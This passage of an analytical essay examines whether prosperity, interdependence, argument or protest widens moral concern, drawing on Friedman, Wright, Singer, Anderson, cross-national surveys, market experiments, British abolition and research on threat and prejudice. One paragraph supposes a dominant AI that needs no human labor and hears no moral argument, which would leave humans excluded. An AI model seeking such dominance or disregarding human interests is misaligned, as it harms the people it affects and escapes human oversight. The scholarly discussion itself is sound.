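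Friedman's argument depends on the two kinds of satisfaction being at least partly substitutes, an assumption he states openly. To see why, let *g* be how far a person has risen above their own past, let *r* be how far they are ahead of their neighbors, and suppose that satisfaction is √(*g* + *r*). If *g* is 0, moving from *r* = 1 to *r* = 2 adds √2 − √1, or about 0.41. If *g* is 8, the same move adds √10 − √9, or about 0.16, so a person whose income is growing has much less to gain from pulling ahead of the neighbors. But if satisfaction were *g* + *r*, the move would add 1 in both cases, and growth would not reduce rivalry.

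Friedman adds, following Adam Smith, that people get used to any permanent situation. Prosperity therefore stops helping once it becomes normal, and a society has to keep growing to stay tolerant. Most people must also share in the growth. The median American family's income barely outpaced inflation from the early 1970s to the early 1990s, even though the economy grew. Friedman blames this stagnation for much of the hostility to immigrants that returned in those years.

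The 1930s are the hardest case for Friedman. He says American society became more open during the Depression, and suggests this may have been because the distress was so severe and widespread that people felt they were all suffering together. But Germany suffered more from the Depression than any other European country, and the Nazi share of the vote rose from 2.8 percent in 1928 to 37 percent in 1932. If such distress can lead to either solidarity or Nazism, something other than the growth rate must explain the difference. Growth can also take a long time to have any effect. Friedman attributes the discriminatory American immigration law of 1924 to the slumps after the First World War, but Congress did not replace its quota system until 1965, after two decades of postwar prosperity.

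Friedman answers that he is describing a predominant tendency, not a law of physics. In 2005 he forecast that continued growth would eventually bring the Chinese more political freedom, probably before they reached Western incomes. China has since become several times richer, but it remains a one-party state, and its treatment of the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority, became much harsher during the boom. He set no date, so the forecast could still come true, but China's record so far gives little support to the idea that growth alone is enough.

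Inclusion may also cause growth. Friedman points out that an economy wastes labor if it bars half the population from certain jobs because of their sex and a sixth of the rest because of their skin color. An employer who notices this has a selfish reason to end discrimination, regardless of how fast incomes are rising.

### Interdependence

The journalist Robert Wright explains widening moral concern mainly through mutual gain. In an interview excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Zerosum vs. Non-Zerosum Games*, he illustrates the idea with tennis. A singles match is zero-sum because every point that is good for one player is bad for the other, while doubles partners have a non-zero-sum relation because they win or lose each point together.

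Wright, in *Nonzero*, argues that societies must adopt new technologies to stay strong, and that these technologies often increase the number of people who profit from the system and so hold some power in it. Over the centuries, mutual dependence has spread across the planet. According to *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the book, the logical outcome is some form of global governance, because problems like disease and environmental destruction are too large for any one country to solve.

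Wright uses a claim about psychology to connect shared interests to moral concern. In *Why We Think They Hate Us*, an essay adapted from a later book, he says that people have a "moral imagination", the ability to put themselves in someone else's place, and that it expands toward those they can gain from and contracts toward rivals. When a friend complains about an arrogant colleague, we search our memory for someone who treated us the same way, but when an enemy makes the same complaint, we wonder why he whines so much. Wright thinks natural selection favored this difference because an ally's success helps us, while in a public quarrel we benefit from sincerely believing that a rival has no valid grievance. Because moral imagination responds to perceived interests, television pictures of a few people burning flags can shut off sympathy for millions who would make good partners.

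A chance of mutual gain does not make cooperation the most profitable choice. The philosopher Richard Joyce, replying to the essay, imagines two strangers who meet on a mountain path, one with spare food and the other with spare water. They could trade or walk past each other, but if one of them is strong enough and safe from punishment, he may do better by hitting the other on the head and taking everything.

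The same is true of countries. Suppose a strong country gains 10 a year from trade with a weak neighbor and expects the trade to last ten years, for a total gain of 100. It could instead seize the neighbor's land, worth 60, at a cost of 20 in fighting, for a net gain of 40, so trade is better. Now suppose machines start making most of what the neighbor used to sell, and the trade is worth only 2 a year, or 20 in total. Seizure is now better, although the neighbor has done nothing to provoke it. Trade would be better again only if the neighbor could raise the cost of fighting above 40.

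Joyce doubts that self-interest can produce moral inclusion rather than just strategic tolerance. A bribe can get someone to say that 1 + 1 = 3, but it can't easily get them to believe it, and the prospect of profit can likewise make people behave tolerantly without making them care. Wright answers that interdependence widens moral concern mainly through emotions rather than calculation. If he is right, the merchant from the first section, who cared only that the goods kept arriving, might after years of trade come to sympathize with the people of the port and object to their enslavement. That would be moral inclusion, even if evolution gave humans this sympathy because it was useful.

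Joyce doubts that humans have such a mechanism. People can weave baskets without an instinct for basket-weaving, and general intelligence might likewise be enough to tell partners from rivals. Wright cites research on reciprocal altruism and on chimpanzees, which respond differently to allies and competitors, but Joyce replies that this could be evidence of something much narrower, such as an instinct for trade. The dispute matters here because an agent that recognized mutual gain by calculation alone would have no sympathy left over when the gain ended.

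Even on Wright's view, concern shrinks when the relation becomes zero-sum, and it may never start toward beings who have nothing to offer. Buchanan and Powell raise this problem against the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who argues that wealthy countries cannot safely neglect the poor now that technology makes violent retaliation easier. They reply that exploited groups often cannot force a change by making life unpleasant for their exploiters, and that the animal welfare movement protects creatures that cannot retaliate at all. In answer to a theory about empathy, they also mention that neighbors killed many of the victims of the Rwandan genocide. Neighbors usually depend on one another in many small ways, but this did not save those victims.

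Interdependence is best seen as a strong cause of strategic tolerance and a possible cause of moral inclusion. If it does lead to inclusion, habit or law could sustain that inclusion for a while after the relationship stops being profitable, but Wright's mechanism would then work against it.

### Argument and protest

Some philosophers think moral concern can spread even when it doesn't benefit the people who extend it. Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, starts from an inherited drive to help kin and members of one's own community. Once humans could talk, they had to justify their conduct to the rest of the group. A hunter who wants the largest share of the meat can't persuade others by saying it would benefit him. He needs a reason they could accept too, such as having taken the greatest risk, and he would then have to accept the same reason from someone else. People who get used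 to reasoning this way can notice that their group is only one among many, just as each of them is only one person among many. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that can carry people further than they meant to go. He thinks it should take them as far as equal consideration for every being that can feel pleasure or pain.

If that is how it works, the change came remarkably late. Buchanan and Powell note that humans have been able to follow norms, take another's perspective and prefer consistent beliefs for tens or hundreds of thousands of years, yet for nearly all of that time they restricted their moral judgments to their own group. Moral concern can't widen without the capacity to reason, but that capacity doesn't explain why it widened when it did.

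Moral concern also failed to widen even when people already had the arguments for it. Early Christians taught that the distinction between slave and free vanishes in Christ. Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* relates that they concluded physical slavery was unimportant and Christian slaves should submit to it. Antislavery arguments could also backfire. Many eighteenth-century writers answered racists by saying that slavery had degraded the minds of the enslaved, and *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments* shows that some people used this claim to oppose immediate abolition.

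The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson explains these failures by arguing that power biases moral reasoning. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she gives the example of Nicolas de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century philosopher who opposed slavery. He wanted equal rights for women at once, but was willing to keep most slaves in bondage for decades to spare the economy and their owners. Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than Northern workers. Debate alone could have gone on forever, because the people who benefited from slavery also decided which arguments to take seriously.

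Anderson argues that pressure from below can correct the bias. Slaves ran away, broke tools and published testimony about their treatment, while abolitionists organized petitions and boycotted sugar. The escapes were also evidence. It was very hard to claim that slaves were better off when a steady stream of them escaped to the North and no stream of free workers went south to be enslaved. Disruption also stopped the powerful from ignoring their critics and carrying on as usual. University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts Anderson's example of John Newton, a devout Christian who traded in slaves without scruples and looked back on it with horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge the trade.

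In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) adds a second way to discover better norms, which she calls experiments in living. Condorcet could only guess what emancipation would do to an economy, but once some places had freed their slaves, people elsewhere could look at the results.

Protest alone doesn't explain why moral concern widened when it did, however. Slaves resisted in antiquity too, and Spartacus led tens of thousands of them against Rome, yet no movement to abolish slavery followed. Unlike him, British abolitionists had a literate public and a free press, which owe a good deal to economic development. Material conditions were therefore part of what allowed the abolitionists' arguments to work.

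Anderson's account also has trouble with beings who cannot protest, such as infants and farm animals. Both have gained some legal protection because other people campaigned for them. An excluded group may therefore manage without power of its own if it has advocates among the powerful, but a group with neither would be much worse off. When protest works by hurting the interests of its targets, it may at first produce only strategic tolerance. Anderson says that Northern businesses pressed the Southern branches of department stores to desegregate because segregation was making them look bad. Desegregating did not require managers to change their moral views, though some may have done so.

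### Where the explanations disagree

The first two cases in the table separate wealth from growth. In a rich society whose incomes have stopped rising, people may still feel safe, so moral concern can persist under the luxury good hypothesis and Inglehart and Welzel's theory, but Friedman expects it to shrink. In a poor society that is growing fast, Friedman's theory gives more reason to expect moral concern to widen than the other two do.

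The other two cases matter most for AI, because a dominant AI might not need human labor and might not have to listen to human arguments. When a rich society no longer needs an outgroup's work, Wright's mechanism works against including the outgroup. Anderson's mechanism also weakens, since a strike doesn't threaten an employer who can do without the workers. But Singer's reason for including the outgroup, that its members can suffer, is as good as before.

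A secure ruler who never hears a moral argument is a difficult case for all of these explanations. Plenty of Roman aristocrats grew up in comfort and kept slaves all their lives, so security alone is not enough to widen moral concern. The ruler might work out alone that others' interests count, but in Singer's account people learned to reason impartially because they had to justify themselves to others, and this ruler does not have to.

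Friedman addresses the first two cases himself. Most of the other entries are inferences from each mechanism.

| Explanation | Rich but stagnant society | Poor but fast-growing society | Rich society that no longer needs an outgroup's labor | Secure ruler never confronted with moral argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxury good hypothesis (Buchanan and Powell) | Inclusion can last while people are safe and believe they are | Inclusion is unlikely to be widespread and stable until harsh conditions end | Inclusion can last, because it does not depend on usefulness | Inclusion is possible but unlikely without a culture of criticizing norms |
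| Secure childhood (Inglehart and Welzel) | Tolerance persists unless survival feels uncertain again | Tolerance rises slowly, as children raised in security grow up | Tolerance persists if the majority still feels secure | A secure upbringing favors tolerance, but concern for others need not follow |
| Rising living standards (Friedman) | Intolerance grows | Tolerance grows early, if most people share the gains | Tolerance depends on whether most incomes are still rising | Continued gains reduce rivalry but supply no concern |
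| Interdependence (Wright) | Concern shrinks if people come to see one group's gain as another's loss | Concern spreads to those whom trade makes useful | Concern shrinks unless the outgroup is useful in another way or can retaliate | Concern is unlikely for anyone the ruler neither needs nor fears |
| Reasoning (Singer) | Arguments for inclusion keep their force | Inclusion can spread if people must justify themselves in public | Inclusion should last, because the outgroup can still suffer | Inclusion depends on the ruler's choosing to reason impartially |
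| Protest and experiments in living (Anderson) | Inclusion depends on whether excluded groups can organize | The same, and growth helps if it spreads literacy and a free press | Inclusion is harder to win or defend, because strikes lose their force | The ruler's bias goes uncorrected, so exclusion is likely |

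## Does prosperity widen moral concern?

If prosperity widens moral concern, people in rich countries should on average show wider concern than people in poor ones. Two teams looked for this pattern in large international surveys, and neither found it.

### Rich countries and poor countries

Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2022), in *Moral Expansiveness Around the World*, gave the Moral Expansiveness Scale to 6,665 people at universities in 36 countries. The average score was 46 out of 90. Only about 4 percent of the variation in scores was between countries, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 2.6 points between national averages, compared with 13 points between individuals. Neither income per head nor a broader index of prosperity predicted a country's average score. The homicide rate, the study's closest measure of physical danger, did not predict it either.

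People's beliefs about their own society mattered a little more. In the team's model, within a country, a one-unit rise in trust in others went with a score 0.88 points higher on the 90-point scale, and a one-unit rise in the perceived gap between the richest and the poorest went with a score 0.53 points lower. Actual inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient (0 if everyone has the same amount, 1 if one person has everything), made no detectable difference.

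Kirkland and colleagues suggest that a visible gap between rich and poor undermines trust, and that people who trust less care about fewer beings. This would fit Buchanan and Powell's account, since distrust of people in general is close to a sense of threat. But participants answered all the questions in one sitting, so caring about more beings could instead make it easier to trust.

The finding on national wealth is weaker than it looks. The model included income, prosperity, democracy and homicide together, and 41 samples are too few to separate their influences well because rich countries also tend to be democratic and safe. The margin of error for prosperity ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 2.3, which is wide given how little national averages differ. The participants were also mostly students, with an average age under 22, and a student in Kampala has probably had a more secure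 life than most Ugandans.

Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, avoided the problem with students by surveying 63,788 people in nationally representative samples from 60 countries, which together have 85 percent of the world's population. Interviewers asked people to imagine dividing $1,000, or a comparable local sum, between two others with the same standard of living, keeping none for themselves. In some questions, the recipients were a stranger from the respondent's own country and someone closer, such as a relative, a neighbor or a person of the same religion. In another, they were a compatriot and someone from anywhere in the world. A person's universalism is the percentage they give to the more distant recipient, so an even split scores 50.

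The score depends on how much weight a person gives to one recipient relative to the other. Let *a* be the weight on the insider's welfare and *b* the weight on the stranger's. If the benefit of money rises with the logarithm of the amount, the best share for the insider is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Someone who cares three times as much about a cousin as about a stranger gives the cousin 3/(3 + 1), or 75 percent, and scores 25. Weights of 0.03 and 0.01 would give the same result. A person who cares very little about anyone can therefore still be a perfect universalist, provided the two weights are equal. The survey measures how evenly people spread their concern, not how much concern they have.

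National averages ranged from about 26 in China, India and Israel to 46 in Ethiopia. Richer countries were slightly less universalist, with a correlation of −0.24 between universalism and the logarithm of income per head, although this could be chance (*p* = 0.07). The difference came entirely from the questions about compatriots, where the correlation was −0.43, compared with −0.01 on the question about foreigners. Within countries, too, richer people were slightly less universalist.

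Ethiopia's survey results are weaker evidence against the luxury good hypothesis than they first appear, because people in a society where exclusion is lethal can evidently still divide imaginary money evenly. The country is large and poor, and its respondents showed unusually even concern for strangers. But the interviews ran from September 2020 to February 2021, and in November 2020 a civil war began in Ethiopia in which armed men massacred civilians because of their ethnicity.

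The measure has some connection to conduct. People who split the money evenly were about 6 percentage points more likely to have helped a stranger in the past month than people who gave everything to the insider. But Boyer Kassem and Duchene, in *How to properly measure moral universalism*, object to how the instructions for such measures distinguish insiders from outsiders. They think researchers should use new instructions even if these would not have changed the earlier results.

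Cappelen and colleagues found stronger links with how societies organize themselves. Universalism was lower where extended families were tightly knit and where farmers had historically relied on irrigation, which requires close cooperation among neighbors. It was higher in democracies, and people who had lived through more years of democracy were more universalist than others of the same age and country. The team reversed the answers of the 7 percent of respondents who seemed to have answered backwards, and without that correction this last result is no longer statistically significant.

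Neither survey refutes the luxury good hypothesis, because answers from a single year don't show whether inclusion is stable. But if wealth by itself had a large effect on attitudes to outsiders, some sign of it should have appeared among 60 countries with incomes as different as Norway's and Zambia's.

### Growth and zero-sum beliefs

These results fit Friedman's view that moral concern depends on whether living standards are rising, whatever their level. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*. They asked roughly 20,400 US residents whether gains for one ethnic group, income class or country generally come at the expense of others, and whether noncitizens' gains come at the expense of citizens. They combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1, which averaged 0.51.

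People whose families had moved up thought in less zero-sum terms. For each step respondents had risen above their parents on a five-step scale of relative income, their zero-sum score was 0.022 lower, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Moving down made less difference. The team also used the World Values Survey, which has one question on the subject, to compare people from the same country who were born at different times. Among 91,029 people, those whose country's economy had grown faster during their first 20 years were less zero-sum in their thinking as adults.

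Because this comparison holds the country constant, permanent differences between rich and poor nations cannot explain the result. The result fits Inglehart's view that childhood conditions have lasting effects. But the effect is small. With a slope of −0.372, an extra 3 percentage points of growth every year for 20 years would lower a person's score by about 0.011 (0.372 × 0.03) on a scale from 0 to 1.

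It is also unclear how much a less zero-sum outlook contributes to moral inclusion. Zero-sum thinkers in the American survey wanted tighter limits on immigration, as Friedman would expect. But they were also more supportive of affirmative action for women and Black Americans and of redistribution to the poor. Someone who believes the rich got rich at others' expense has a reason to side with the people who lost.

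Black respondents had the most zero-sum outlook of any racial group, especially if they knew of enslaved ancestors. Chinoy and colleagues point out that slavery really was zero-sum, or worse. A zero-sum outlook can therefore come from having been on the losing side and need not express hostility. Growth seems to make people's outlook less zero-sum, which moves them toward including some outgroups but away from policies designed to include others.

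### Trade without wealth

Rich societies usually trade a great deal, so it is hard to tell whether wealth or dealing with strangers has made their people fairer to outsiders. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich et al. (2010) separated the two by studying some people who buy most of their food and others who hunt, herd or grow it. They ran experiments with 2,148 people in 15 populations, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to wage workers in Missouri, with a day's local wages at stake.

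In one of the experiments, the ultimatum game, the first player offers a share of a sum of money to an anonymous second player, who has said in advance which offers are acceptable. If the offer is acceptable, they split the money that way, and otherwise both get nothing. A second player who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so an equally selfish first player who expected this would offer the minimum. A generous offer may show a sense of fairness, but may also show fear of rejection. The dictator game removes that fear, because the second player has to take whatever the first one gives.

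Henrich's team measured market integration as the percentage of its calories that a household bought, averaged over the community. An increase of 20 percentage points was associated with offers about 2 points higher in the ultimatum game and 3.4 points higher in the dictator game. The effect was at least as large in the dictator game, where generosity has no strategic benefit, which suggests that people had internalized the norm of fairness. Across the 15 populations, market integration accounted for about half the variation in average dictator offers, which ranged from 26 to 47 percent of the stake. Two populations in New Guinea were exceptions because they made fairly high offers but bought little food.

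Income and wealth did not predict offers in the dictator game, or in all the games combined. In another game, where a bystander could pay to punish a low offer, offers rose with wealth but fell with income. If prosperity itself made people fair to strangers, these results should have been much more consistent. But most of the participants were poor by Western standards, so the study cannot show what happens when a whole society becomes rich.

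The recipients in these games were anonymous rather than known to be outsiders. *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* (Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco, 2023) came closer to testing how people treat an outgroup. The researchers gave 543 people in 13 Greenland villages a chance to gain by breaking rules. Some villagers take part in the market economy while their neighbors live mainly by traditional subsistence, which allowed comparisons within the same village. Market participants behaved more morally toward anonymous others and distinguished less between their own community and outsiders. However, people who were already fair to outsiders may have been more likely to go into market work.

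A third test covers societies that never had modern wealth. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke (2023) used a catalogue of folklore from 943 pre-industrial groups. He compared how often each group's stories touched on trade and money with how often they touched on universal values, such as fairness and tolerance, rather than family, homeland and obedience. Groups whose stories had one standard deviation more market themes were 0.40 standard deviations more universalist (margin of error 0.29 to 0.52).

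The pattern held between groups living less than 100 kilometers apart. Enke also used the location of historical trade routes and the local variety of natural environments to isolate differences in trade that a group's morals are unlikely to have caused. He tentatively concludes that trade caused part of the link. Stories that dealt more with education were less universalist, so the result doesn't seem to reflect modernization in general. The method is crude because it counts a tale that mocks a fair judge the same as one that praises him.

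In a review of this research, Enke describes an emerging consensus that groups differ in their moral values partly because morality evolved to support economic cooperation. People learn to value fairness toward strangers where they benefit from dealing with them. In his article for the IMF (2025), he adds that universalist values tend to develop where kinship networks are looser. This account is close to Wright's theory, but it also supports part of Buchanan and Powell's. They count the lack of markets among the harsh conditions of the ancestral environment, and they cite Henrich's experiments as evidence that exclusion is flexible. The evidence that markets widen moral concern is now fairly good, and considerably better than the evidence that a material surplus does.

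But markets give people a reason to be fair only to those they trade with. In an experiment by the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech, 46 percent of people who decided alone were willing to let a mouse die for €10, compared with 76 percent of those who bargained over it in a market. Other economists dispute whether the market caused the difference. If it did, the experiment shows how two traders can treat each other well while harming a third party. *Markets and Morality* (Chen and Reinhart, 2024) raises the possibility that some countries could keep getting richer while their people care steadily less about others.

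### British abolition

The Atlantic slave trade was a market that sold people, and its abolition is Buchanan and Powell's main historical example of inclusion following prosperity. They observe that the condemnation of slavery spread roughly when productivity began its remarkable rise in Britain and western Europe, in the mid-eighteenth century.

The dates fit only loosely. The British slave trade reached its height in the second half of the eighteenth century, so the same growth in commerce accompanied both the trade and the movement against it. Most of the public had not yet grown rich when nearly 400,000 people signed petitions against the trade in 1792. By many estimates, ordinary workers' wages rose little until the 1820s. If security was a precondition, Britain met it imperfectly, since it banned the trade in 1807, in the middle of a long war with France and only two years after a serious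 threat of invasion had passed.

The Dutch were probably the richest people in Europe in the seventeenth century, with high literacy and a relatively free press, yet they never produced a mass movement against slavery and kept it in their Caribbean colonies until 1863. The luxury good hypothesis allows for such cases, but this one shows that prosperity explains little by itself.

Prosperity may have helped in a more practical way, by funding efforts to persuade people. According to Buchanan and Powell, abolitionists sent artists onto slave ships under false pretenses to draw the conditions on board, arranged speaking tours for freed Africans and supplied the clergy with ready-made antislavery sermons. Such a campaign needs donors as well as readers, and its success may have depended more on them than on people feeling secure.

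Abolition was expensive for Britain. When Parliament ended slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it paid the owners £20 million, about 40 percent of the government's annual spending. The freed people received nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners without wages for several years. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the slave trade, including naval patrols and lost business, cost around 1.8 percent of national income a year for 60 years.

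These costs are strong evidence that Britain was not merely discarding something it no longer needed. They were also easier for a growing economy to bear. If a country's income per head grows by 1 percent a year, giving up 1.8 percent of it sets incomes back by about two years. For a population on the edge of hunger, the same percentage loss could have caused deaths. The British case therefore supports the modest claim that prosperity let people act on a concern they had acquired for other reasons.

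### How abundance can make exclusion pay

Economic growth can also increase what a group gains by excluding others. Mechanized spinning made cotton cloth cheap, demand for raw cotton rose sharply, and the number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Planters had plenty of fertile land, much of it newly taken from Native Americans, and a strong market for their cotton, so they were not responding to scarcity.

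The Dutch ethnologist Herman Nieboer argued in 1900 that abundant land can lead to slavery, and the economist Evsey Domar developed the argument in 1970. Where anyone can take land and farm it, nobody will work for a landowner for less than they could earn on their own. A landowner who pays that much has nothing left, so the only way to live off other people's labor is to prevent them from leaving. Where land is scarce, people without any have to accept low wages, so forcing them to work is no longer worthwhile.

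Suppose a worker produces goods worth 100 wherever they farm, and that food and guards for a coerced worker cost 60.

| | Free land | Scarce land |
|---|---|---|
| Wage a free worker can demand | 100 | 50 |
| Landowner's profit from hiring | 0 | 50 |
| Landowner's profit from coercion | 40 | 40 |

Coercion is just as profitable in both cases, but the owner can do better by hiring once the workers have nowhere else to go.

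The argument fits the Americas and the spread of serfdom in Russia, Domar's main example, but it fits western Europe less well. The Black Death of the fourteenth century killed at least a third of the population and made labor very scarce, yet serfdom in England declined afterward. Domar recognized this problem. Scarce labor gives landowners a motive to tie workers down, but to do so they also need a government that will catch runaways and neighbors who won't hire them.

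Even with that qualification, the argument seriously challenges any simple link between plenty and inclusion. In Buchanan and Powell's account, severe competition for resources leads people to exclude others. In this argument, the resource is abundant, and the powerful exclude others because they want those people's labor. They don't first need a false belief that those people are dangerous, although slaveholders certainly spread such beliefs.

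Factory farming is a counterexample from rich, safe societies. Laws against animal cruelty spread mainly in prosperous countries, as Buchanan and Powell point out, but industrial animal farming also developed there. Since 1960, real income per person in the United States has more than tripled, and the number of chickens slaughtered each year has risen from under 2 billion to more than 9 billion. Most Americans have information about what chickens can feel, and they could eat well without eating chicken.

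Farmed animals were already outside the moral circle, so factory farming may not have narrowed it, but a theory that prosperity widens the circle should explain why they remain largely outside. Over several generations of unprecedented comfort and safety, dogs and cats have benefited a great deal while chickens have gained only minor protections, and the obvious difference is that people want to eat chickens.

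### Is it enough for inclusion to be cheap?

These cases suggest restating the theory so that concern widens when inclusion costs a group little relative to its income. Buchanan and Powell already say that a bigger surplus makes sharing with strangers less costly, but the burden also depends on how much the group would give up. Let *Y* be a group's annual income and *C* the amount it would give up each year by including an outgroup. The burden of inclusion is then *C*/*Y*. Growth raises *Y*, which makes any fixed sacrifice easier, but it can also raise *C* by a larger proportion, which increases the burden.

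A hypothetical colony has an income of 100, of which 2 comes from forced labor. Freeing the workers would cost it 2 percent of its income. Then a new crop raises its total income to 200 and its income from forced labor to 20. The colony is now twice as rich, but freeing the workers would cost it 10 percent of its income.

The American states fit this version much better than they fit a theory based on wealth alone. In the North, where slavery was a small part of the economy, states began abolishing it in the late 1770s and 1780s. In 1860 free Southerners were on average wealthier than Northerners, largely because some of them owned people, and their states went to war to keep slavery. The British evidence is more mixed. Liverpool, which dominated the slave trade, fought abolition, as expected. But more than 10,000 people in Manchester signed a petition against the trade in the winter of 1787–88,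 though their town sold cloth to slave traders and was coming to depend on slave-grown cotton.

The restated theory has more trouble explaining the case of chickens. Beans are cheaper than meat, so a defender would have to count the pleasure of eating meat, or the effort of changing habits, as part of the cost. That may be fair, since people care about both. But if every reluctance to include a group counts as a cost, the theory becomes true by definition. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure the cost in advance, for example from prices, profits or what people say they would pay to keep a product, and then see whether it predicts which groups gain protection first.

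They would also have to show that people's concern has changed, not just their conduct. Suppose a shopper will pay up to 50 cents extra for a dozen eggs from uncaged hens. If the extra cost falls from 60 cents to 40, the shopper switches. More hens are better off, but the shopper cares no more about them than before, and will switch back if the extra cost rises above 50 cents. People buy more of almost anything when it gets cheaper, so a theory that predicted only this would explain nothing about morality.

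There is some reason to think that what people stand to lose by caring about others affects how much they care. Anderson's slaveholders had an interest in believing that slaves were happy, and convinced themselves of it. *Don't Mind Meat?*, a 2012 study by the psychologist Brock Bastian and colleagues, found that people who expected to eat meat shortly afterward attributed less of a mind to the animal it came from. If people deny a being's capacities because they want to use it, removing the benefit should make them see it more accurately, and they may continue to do so even if the benefit returns.

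This makes the theory testable. Suppose meat grown from cells became cheaper than chicken and just as good. Chicken farming would shrink whether or not anyone cared more about the birds. But if the restated theory is right about moral concern, people should also begin to rate chickens' interests more highly and support laws to protect them. If the price of cultivated meat later rose again, at least some of them should refuse to go back to chicken. The British kept paying for decades to suppress the slave trade, which suggests that concern can outlast the conditions that allowed it to develop.

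## Do threat and competition narrow moral concern?

Buchanan and Powell's second hypothesis is that gains in moral inclusion can erode when harsh conditions return, or when enough people believe they have. This is easier to test than the effect of wealth, because harvests, epidemics and wars come and go quickly enough for researchers to compare the same places under different conditions. But most of the evidence concerns dislike of outsiders or violence against them, and people can dislike a group without thinking its interests count for nothing.

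### Competition between groups

In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys, all about 11 years old and from similar families, to a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment* describes how the boys formed two groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, which competed and then had to cooperate. During a tournament with prizes only for the winners, the groups burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. Eating together did not calm them. They became friendlier after the staff arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a failed water supply and a truck that would not start. After the tournament, only about 6 percent of the friends the Rattlers named were Eagles, but by the end of the camp 36 percent were.

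Sherif had tried the same thing a year earlier in New York State and failed. When clothes went missing, the boys decided that the laundry had mixed them up. When someone cut down the Panthers' flag, the Pythons swore on a Bible that they had not done it, and the quarrel died down. They eventually worked out that the staff were provoking them. The boys had made friends across the whole camp before Sherif divided them, and in 1954 he kept the two groups apart from the start.

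The writer Gina Perry went through Sherif's papers and tracked down some of the boys, whom she in effect debriefed 60 years late (Perry 2018, *'Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative'*). *Them and Us* (2018), a review in the Dublin Review of Books of her book on the camps, concludes that Sherif seems to have manipulated the experiment to get the result his theory required, but that the theory may still be right. Even without manipulation, two groups of boys provide only one comparison, and Sherif had no control camp without a tournament. The camps show that competition can turn similar children against each other within days. The failed camp suggests that earlier friendships can prevent this.

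Later researchers have relied mainly on questionnaires. Riek, Mania and Gaertner (2006), in *Intergroup threat and outgroup attitudes*, combined 95 samples and found that five kinds of perceived threat were associated with negative attitudes toward outgroups. Psychologists distinguish realistic threats, to a group's power, resources or safety, from symbolic threats, to its values or way of life. In one survey of about 370 people, *Prejudice and Feeling of Threat towards Syrian Refugees*, prejudice correlated with both realistic threat (0.38) and symbolic threat (0.40), so each could account for about 15 percent of the variation in prejudice.

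These correlations can't show whether perceived threat or negative attitudes came first, since someone who already dislikes refugees will readily agree that they take people's jobs. Riek and colleagues also count negative stereotypes as a kind of threat, and these are hard to tell apart from negative attitudes. In the 1990s the psychologist Victoria Esses and her colleagues ruled out prior dislike by having Canadian students read about a fictitious group of immigrants. The students judged the group less favorably if the text presented its members as competitors for scarce jobs.

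Scarcity may also affect whom people see as an outsider. In one study in *Economic scarcity alters the perception of race*, Krosch and Amodio (2014) flashed words on a screen for 20 milliseconds, too briefly to read, before showing faces that blended photographs of a Black and a White person. After words related to scarcity, participants needed less of the Black photograph in a face to classify it as Black. In another study, participants received $10 to divide, and some were told that they could have received $100. The researchers used each group's choices among blurred images to reconstruct how its members pictured a Black person. Other people judged the picture from the group told about the $100 to be darker and more stereotypically Black, and in a final study participants gave the person in that picture less money.

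The last two results are less secure than they look. The researchers averaged the choices of everyone in each condition into one picture, then had many raters judge the two pictures. Any two such averages will differ a little by chance, and with enough raters even that difference becomes statistically significant. The psychologist Jeremy Cone and colleagues showed in 2021 that this procedure produces too many false positives.

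The effect on classification has some independent support. The psychologist Christopher Rodeheffer and colleagues found that people who had been thinking about scarcity were more likely to classify mixed-race faces as Black. Thinking about abundance made no difference relative to a neutral condition, which suggests that scarcity narrows the ingroup more than abundance widens it. Krosch and Amodio later reported that scarcity disrupts how people's brains process Black faces, but they were following up their own work, so this is weaker confirmation than a replication by another team.

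The coronavirus pandemic allowed researchers to study a real economic threat, with mixed results. In the first experiment of *Effects of COVID-19 related economic threat on political conservatism, xenophobia*, Americans became more xenophobic after reading about the pandemic's economic damage. But *COVID-19, economic threat and identity status*, which tracked Canadians' prejudice against Chinese people over time, did not find more prejudice among those who felt economically deprived. Each extra point on a scale of personal deprivation was associated with 24 percent higher odds of being in a group whose prejudice was low and falling rather than low and fluctuating.

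### Bad harvests and falling prices

If scarcity leads to persecution, persecution should be more common after bad harvests. Anderson, Johnson and Koyama tested this in *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, using data on 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800. They took the dates of 821 expulsions and 545 pogroms from an encyclopedia of Jewish history, and used summer temperatures reconstructed from tree rings, ice cores and old documents. Persecuting a minority can damage trade, so a link between poverty and persecution could run in either direction. Using temperature avoids this problem because persecution doesn't affect the weather.

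On average, a Jewish community had about a 2 percent chance of being attacked or expelled in any five-year period, which implies about a one in three chance of at least one persecution in a century. After five years in which the growing season was a third of a degree Celsius colder than usual, the risk for the next five years rose to between 3 and 3.5 percent. Persecutions had no association with temperatures in later years, as expected if cold was the cause. Excluding the expulsions from Spain and Portugal in the 1490s roughly halves the increase, and in the strictest analysis of year-by-year data the increase is not distinguishable from zero.

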